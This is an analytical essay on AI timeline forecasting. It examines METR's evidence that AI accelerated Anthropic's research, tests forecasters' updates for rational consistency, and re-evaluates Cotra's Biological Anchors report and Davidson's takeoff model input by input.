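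Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were proprietary. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR admitted readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

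In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If everyone at the company had that gain, Greenblatt's formula would imply that research went 3.9 times as fast even with no extra compute, which is above METR's own range of 1.3 to 3. Either the staff overestimated their productivity or too few people had used the model for long enough to affect the company's overall pace.

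METR then looked for other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. Checking whether a cause can explain how long an acceleration lasted is a sensible way to rule out a one-off gain.

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) proposes that the acceleration may come from growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, which is separate from training compute. If a company can run many more experiments, its researchers may improve algorithms faster even with the same help from AI. The acceleration would then last only as long as experimental compute kept growing quickly. A good test would compare periods or teams with similar experimental compute but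 different access to the best internal models. If progress is faster where people have better AI, experimental compute can't fully explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli also objects to how much forecasters concluded from the result. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research. Most people who expect AGI to take decades accept that it may, but doubt that an AI superhuman at AI research would quickly learn everything else, for instance because it would lack data from other fields. METR's evidence is not directly about that step, so it should change their views about AGI much less than their views about automated research. Tadepalli had first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. After more thought and new evidence, he became less comfortable with the explainer and told his readers so.

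The forecasters have investigated several possible reasons for their error but reached no strong conclusions. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. One of their new methods was to keep the old model and select only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Selecting futures that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May made the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures that reach 1.7.

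Selecting these futures is correct if the model is right, but a result with a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt it. Suppose a forecaster gave the model a 90% chance of being broadly right, and thought the speedup would have a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the speedup, they should lower the 90% to about 55% and give other methods almost half the weight in their forecast. The Project did compare the selected futures with simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These are also new dated predictions, so the November revision meets Lakatos's first requirement, and readers will learn by mid-2028 whether it meets the second.

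### Why a fixed-date probability shouldn't drift

A forecaster's median date can move later every year without any mistake, but their probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, should equal the average of the probabilities they might give after later news, weighted by how likely each one is. If they give 50% today but expect to give 40% next month, they have left something they already believe out of today's forecast, and they should lower the probability now.

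Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, including 5% for the coming year. If AGI arrives that year, the probability rises to 100%. If it doesn't, and there is no other news, the probability falls to 30 out of 95, or about 31.6%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 31.6%, which is the original 35%. A small fall after each year without AGI is therefore expected. A much larger fall, or a steady rise, is a concern if anyone could have predicted it in advance.

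Zvi accuses forecasters of this kind of error. He thinks they should have made many of their November changes months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a faster internal pace. The Project's August update gives his view some support. In it, Halstead noted that he had become more optimistic about spending on AI since December, while the model still used December's inputs. He also mentioned rumours of an unused gain from pretraining that might speed up progress in 2026. Both pointed to an earlier date, but he also knew of reasons for a later one, and hindsight makes it easy to remember only the warnings that proved correct.

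Lifland has tried to correct for predictable errors in his own models. In April 2025 his model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. Critics found some within months, and correcting them made the dates later. In August 2026 he again set his forecast later than the model's, but by a smaller amount because the new model was better tested. Three months later, the surprise was in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates. Allowing for unknown errors is sensible if past errors were mostly in one direction, but two cases are too few to establish that.

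His longer record looks more like drift. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Time passing without AGI would by itself have pushed the median later, but all five changes moved it earlier. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all five going the same way would be 1 in 16. That is some evidence of drift, but the next two changes went the other way, and a reader who picks out the longest run after seeing the whole series will often find a similar one by chance.

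### Comparing movement with what the forecaster learned

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), two economists, developed a test that works even without a consistent direction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, they compare how much a probability moves with how much more certain the forecaster becomes. For a probability *p*,

**movement = sum of (new probability − old probability)²**

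**uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)**

Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster updates rationally, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose they are at 50% and will move to 70% or 30%, with equal probability, when news arrives. Movement will be 0.2², or 0.04. Uncertainty will fall from 0.25 to 0.21, which is also 0.04.

Suppose a forecaster's probability for some fixed date goes from 0.50 to 0.20, then to 0.45 and 0.30. The movement is 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 0.175, but uncertainty fell only from 0.25 to 0.21, a reduction of 0.04. The forecaster changed their mind a lot and became hardly any more certain. If this happens regularly, they are probably overreacting to news or changing their mind for no good reason. Too little movement suggests that they are ignoring evidence until very late.

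Some changes in a forecast come only from thinking again. A commenter on the April update on LessWrong first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers more closely and found he was near Lifland on both the Automated Coder and AGI. He said his views weren't very stable on reflection. Such changes may improve a forecast, but people who make them often will move their probabilities more than the evidence justifies.

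A single series proves little, because movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average. Suppose a perfectly rational forecaster starts at 50% and moves up or down by 20 points twice, with equal chances each time. The total movement is always 0.08. Half the time they end up back at 50%, and their uncertainty has not fallen. The other half they end at 90% or 10%, and it has fallen by 0.16. The average reduction is 0.08, equal to the movement, but anyone who saw only one series would conclude that the forecaster had moved either far too much or far too little.

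Kokotajlo's forecasts allow a rough version of the calculation. In January 2025 his median year for AGI was 2027, so he gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. After he moved his median to 2030, the chance was about 20%, according to Lifland. In November 2026 it was somewhere between 35% and 65%, based on the range for the whole team. If we use 50% as the last value, the movement is 0.18 and the reduction in uncertainty is zero. This looks like overreaction, but three rounded numbers are very little evidence, and the latest one assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

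More series would help if they were independent. In the example with two 20-point moves, the difference between movement and reduction is either plus or minus 0.08. To detect an average excess of 0.02 with reasonable confidence, a reader would need about 64 such series. Kokotajlo's probabilities for 2027, 2028 and 2030 wouldn't count as three independent series, because the same news moves them all. He and other forecasters could reach 64 faster by publishing monthly probabilities for dozens of questions that will be answered within a year, on different subjects such as benchmark scores, revenue and chip production.

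## A worked re-evaluation: the Biological Anchors forecast

Cotra had done most of the work on her Biological Anchors report by July 2020, a month after OpenAI released GPT-3. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the report's result as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner. Because Cotra published a separate number for each input, readers can work out which were wrong, how far each error moved the date, and whether anyone could have noticed the error at the time.

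### From the brain to a date

To estimate the computation needed with the methods of 2020, Cotra gave most weight to three versions based on the human brain (65% in total, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre). In these versions,

**training compute = calculations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points**

The first factor comes from estimates of how much computation the brain does, and the third from the observed relationship between a model's size and the data it needs. Cotra called the second the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience the model needs to get one useful lesson. A language model predicting the next word needs about a second of experience, but a model learning how to master new skills might need hours or more. The effective horizon length is different from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished model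 can do.

Suppose a model does 10^16 calculations per second and needs 22 trillion data points. Training takes about 2 × 10^29 calculations if each data point lasts a second, 8 × 10^32 if it lasts an hour and 7 × 10^36 if it lasts a year. Cotra's other anchors were the computation a brain does during childhood, a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and the computation of all animal brains in evolutionary history. Her overall median was about 10^35 calculations, 12 *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) more than the roughly 10^23 that GPT-3 had taken.

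To estimate when a developer could afford this, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until 2040, after which its growth would slow towards that of the economy. She also assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. With these inputs, the chance that someone could afford the training was about 8% by 2030 and 46% by 2050. Later accounts put the model's median at 2052 or 2053.

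### Davidson's extension

Cotra extended past rates of progress without modelling how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson added this feedback in 2023, which moved the median forecast to 2043.

Scott Alexander explained Davidson's new model in an Astral Codex Ten review. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He thought the second kind would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, but allowed for anything from ten to a billion times. In the model, AI attracts more investment and does more of the research as it crosses this gap.

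One of Davidson's examples shows how strong the feedback could be. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, the doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If discoveries are 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, the next doubling takes four million researcher-years. A company that had just trained an AGI could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the computing power used for training. If the work could be divided perfectly, the copies would finish in about two weeks, which Davidson rounded up to a month.

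Research can't be divided perfectly, because it also needs chips and long training runs. Davidson represented such bottlenecks with a standard economic formula and set its parameter ρ to −0.5. With that value, in a simple version with two equally important kinds of work, AI that did one kind instantly could raise output at most fourfold unless people did more of the other. At ρ = 0 there would be no limit. He gave each of the model's 16 main parameters a range of values and ran many simulations, in which AI typically took about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them.

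AI-assisted research does not explain why Cotra's date now looks late. In early 2026, Alexander thought such research had barely begun to matter. The speedup that METR found at Anthropic came too late to explain the fast growth between 2020 and 2025.

### Grading each input

In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with measurements from Epoch AI. Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Together with a correction from Cotra herself, it gives these grades:

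| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | Growth rate fairly close |
| Computation per dollar | 10^17 calculations in 2020, doubling every 2.5 years | Growth rate fairly close, but starting value nearly ten times too low |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Longer runs added to the growth in compute |
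| Efficiency of algorithms | Up about 30% a year | Up about 200% a year |
| Computation needed | Median of 10^35 calculations | Nobody knows yet |

By Alexander's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold. About three-quarters of the error, on a log scale, came from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of growing by the assumed 1.3-fold.

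Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to do equally well, which means the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached, and it might require progress on several problems at once.

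The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, so the study underestimated progress at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

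The error in computation per dollar was simpler. She had based her 2020 value on an older chip, on rental prices that large companies don't pay, and on programs that used only a third of a chip's capacity. Correcting these raises the value by factors of about 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to just over nine.

### How much the error moved the date

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time needed to close a gap is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

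**ln(10.7) / ln(3.6) = 1.85**

The same gap therefore closes 1.85 times as fast at the measured rate. Counting from 2020, that takes about 18 years instead of 33, which moves the date from 2053 to 2038.

This calculation is too crude to replace a rerun of the model. Growing 3.6-fold a year for 33 years would add 18 orders of magnitude, but Cotra's median gap was only 12, so 3.6 can't be her average rate over the whole period. From 2025 to 2040, her assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms imply combined growth of only about 2.4-fold a year, and less after that. Closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude at 10.7-fold a year would take less than 12 years, which gives 2032. That is probably too early if the requirement is right, because spending can't keep growing so quickly for long.

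Crox reran Davidson's model, which includes the feedback from AI research, and got about 2030. Alexander attributes the result to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those were one of two changes Crox made. The faster growth alone moved the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 calculations to 2 × 10^32, because he judged that the best AIs of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He considered this change more debatable, and it accounts for about half of the shift. The rerun is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that one bad parameter spoiled the forecast.

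The starting date of 2040 comes from a single run with Davidson's best-guess inputs, which is why it differs from the median of 2043. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* mentions that the model's "aggressive" settings gave 2027, so its structure allowed early dates from the beginning.

### What a sensitivity analysis could have shown in 2020

A *sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time across its plausible range to see how much the result moves. A simplified version of Cotra's model is enough for this. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 calculations. After five years of algorithmic progress at 30% a year, these are equivalent to 1.5 × 10^27 calculations with 2020 algorithms. This effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year until 2040. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, so effective compute grows 1.8-fold a year. It reaches 10^35 in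 2048, a few years before the full model's median.

| Change to the simplified model | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2048 |
| Ten times as much computation needed | 2052 |
| One tenth as much computation needed | 2044 |
| Computation per dollar stops improving in 2025 | 2070 |
| Algorithms halve the computation needed every 36 months | 2050 |
| Every 16 months | 2040 |
| Every 13 months | 2038 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year | 2033 |

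Cotra had access to all three halving times of 13, 16 and 36 months. The 16 months come from her main source, and the other two are the ends of a range that her colleague Paul Christiano drew from an older study of six fields. Her own value, equivalent to about 32 months, was near the slow end of that range, so almost all the other values in it would have given earlier dates. Using the 16 months without adjustment would have moved the date eight years earlier, twice the shift caused by a tenfold error in the estimate of the computation needed.

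The analysis would not have produced the right answer. Even the fastest of the three rates gives 2038, and in 2020 there was little reason to expect algorithms to become three times as efficient every year. But it would have shown that the input Cotra had studied least could move the date by 12 years, and that another month of research would have been most useful there. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them, but she didn't give the uncertain growth rates their own probability distributions.

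In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put superforecasters' predictions from the institute's 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, leaving its estimate of the computation needed unchanged. This moved the median date for transformative AI to about 2090. The largest single cause was the superforecasters' forecast that spending on the biggest training run would double only every 8.4 years from a 2024 level of $35 million.

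Actual spending had passed that level by 2023. The superforecasters had made their predictions two years after Cotra, with more data, and some of those predictions were already wrong. They and Cotra had also mispredicted computation per dollar, though Hadshar found that Cotra's forecast was certain to be closer.

The superforecasters probably didn't accept the model. When asked directly, they put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 below 4%, whereas the model gave 35% with their own inputs. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

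### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method because he expected new kinds of AI to make calculations based on 2020 methods irrelevant. According to *Bio Anchors*, a copy of Alexander's 2022 review, he thought that if one had to use biology, AI training should be compared to something between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as possible out of its experience. He expected new methods to make training more like childhood and reduce the computation needed, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

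Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but Alexander argues that he was wrong about the reason, because no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The reasoning models introduced in 2024 changed the trend in METR's time horizons, but Alexander doesn't think they were the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend entirely on a new paradigm. He also reasoned that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first, so the date should be earlier either way. And a tripling of efficiency every year gives some of the gain he expected from new ideas, although through many improvements within one paradigm.

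The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's complicated calculations mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. The simplified model partly supports him, since its date moves by more than 20 years if hardware stops improving in 2025. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that this assumption held. Nostalgebraist also briefly mentioned that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. This turned out to be his most useful criticism, because the algorithmic forecast was the input that was furthest off.

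Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the criticism that would have been easiest to act on. He thought the model was overconfident because it used a single halving time each for hardware prices and algorithmic requirements. With the four algorithmic halving times of 13, 16, 32 and 36 months, the simplified model gives dates from 2038 to 2050. Giving each halving time some probability would have widened the model's range and made its median earlier. Hobbhahn also correctly predicted faster algorithmic progress, but he had two more years of data than Cotra.

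David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, questioned how Cotra combined her anchors. The right method depends on whether the anchors are rival hypotheses or repeated measurements of the same thing. Suppose one anchor suggests 10^30 calculations, with an error of one order of magnitude, and another suggests 10^36, with an error of three. If they are rival hypotheses and equally likely, the average is 10^33 and the range is very wide. If they are two measurements of the same thing, the more precise one should get more weight, which gives about 10^30.6 and an error of less than one order of magnitude. Cotra treated them as rivals, which better reflects how little anyone knew.

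Alexander found that keeping only the anchor he considers most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the forecast date. He also argues that METR's results rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, since AIs can already do tasks of that length. But here he confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's. Companies trained language models largely to predict the next word, a task with a horizon of about a second, and those models went on to do much longer tasks. This is some evidence that training with short horizons produces more capable models than Cotra expected in 2020.

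### What Cotra changed

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, mainly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since AI could then quickly automate the rest. She had previously pictured AI that could do nearly all remote work, especially science. A system that automated AI research might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so short-horizon training, which takes less compute, seemed more plausible. She also corrected the starting value for computation per dollar and accounted for investment and AI assistance speeding up research.

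A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later noticed that none of Cotra's main changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader of her 2022 post had already asked whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, since more recent data suggested every year. In the simplified model, a doubling every year gives 2037. Cotra's revision was therefore large and in the right direction, but it left her largest known error mostly in place.

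Readers also checked whether Cotra's new probabilities were consistent. She gave 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the chance of transformative AI arriving fell from almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 to one point a year over the next decade. Cotra replied that the boom in spending couldn't last, so later years would add less computation. One reader agreed, but pointed out that the drop made sense only if she was fairly sure the boom would end around 2040. If she was unsure when it would end, her yearly probabilities should fall gradually. Hobbhahn found the same problem in the original model, which used a single value for an uncertain quantity.

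Cotra acknowledged that she might be changing her mind too slowly, because a large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgement and she might want to hold out hope that her original view was right. She also saw pressures towards an early date, since most of her friends expected AI soon and an early date made her career choices look better.

In 2022, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by about 2026. She later gave the same chance to near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026. If these are roughly the same event, she must have become more confident that it was close, because several years without it should have lowered the probability.

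### Was the mechanism right and only the date wrong?

Alexander thinks most of Cotra's premises held up and one bad estimate made her forecast date wrong. Her central claim about mechanism was that scaling up the methods of 2020 would lead to transformative AI, and she gave this an 80% chance of working with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Companies have used far more computation since then, and their models have kept improving, which supports the claim. But nobody can yet check her estimate of how much computation would be enough.

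If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23, it reached about 10^29 in 2026, halfway to the median requirement in orders of magnitude. If AI matches top human experts around the end of 2027, as the AI Futures Project most recently forecast, effective compute would then be about 10^31. Cotra's requirement would be 10,000 times too high, unless that AI still fell well short of being transformative, and her date would have been wrong because of two large errors. If transformative AI instead arrives in the early 2030s after growth at roughly the present rate, her requirement will look about right, and the explanation that only one parameter was wrong will be close to correct.

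The event could also come in about 2050, for instance if growth in compute slows sharply or if the requirement is higher than she thought. Her date would then be right even though her estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong. Events have not yet shown her date to be wrong, though other forecasts now give earlier ones. Alexander calls it 20 years too late by comparison with present opinion, and he notes that Crox's date of 2030 matches the "current vibes". But in his review of Davidson's model, he had worried that forecasters adjust their inputs until the result matches the prevailing view. If they do, agreement with present opinion is poor evidence that the new date is better.

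Holden Karnofsky defended the report on different grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for putting limits on the date. The report has held up well as a reason to take transformative AI this century seriously, but it was much less useful as a guide to the next ten years. A reader who trusted its 8% probability for 2030 would have had little reason to prepare for the dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

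We can also test that 8% against the outcome. The model forecasts when someone could afford the training, and transformative AI could arrive later, so 8% is, if anything, too high as its forecast for arrival. The logarithmic score will be 2.5, a bad miss, if transformative AI exists by the end of 2030, and 0.08 if it doesn't.
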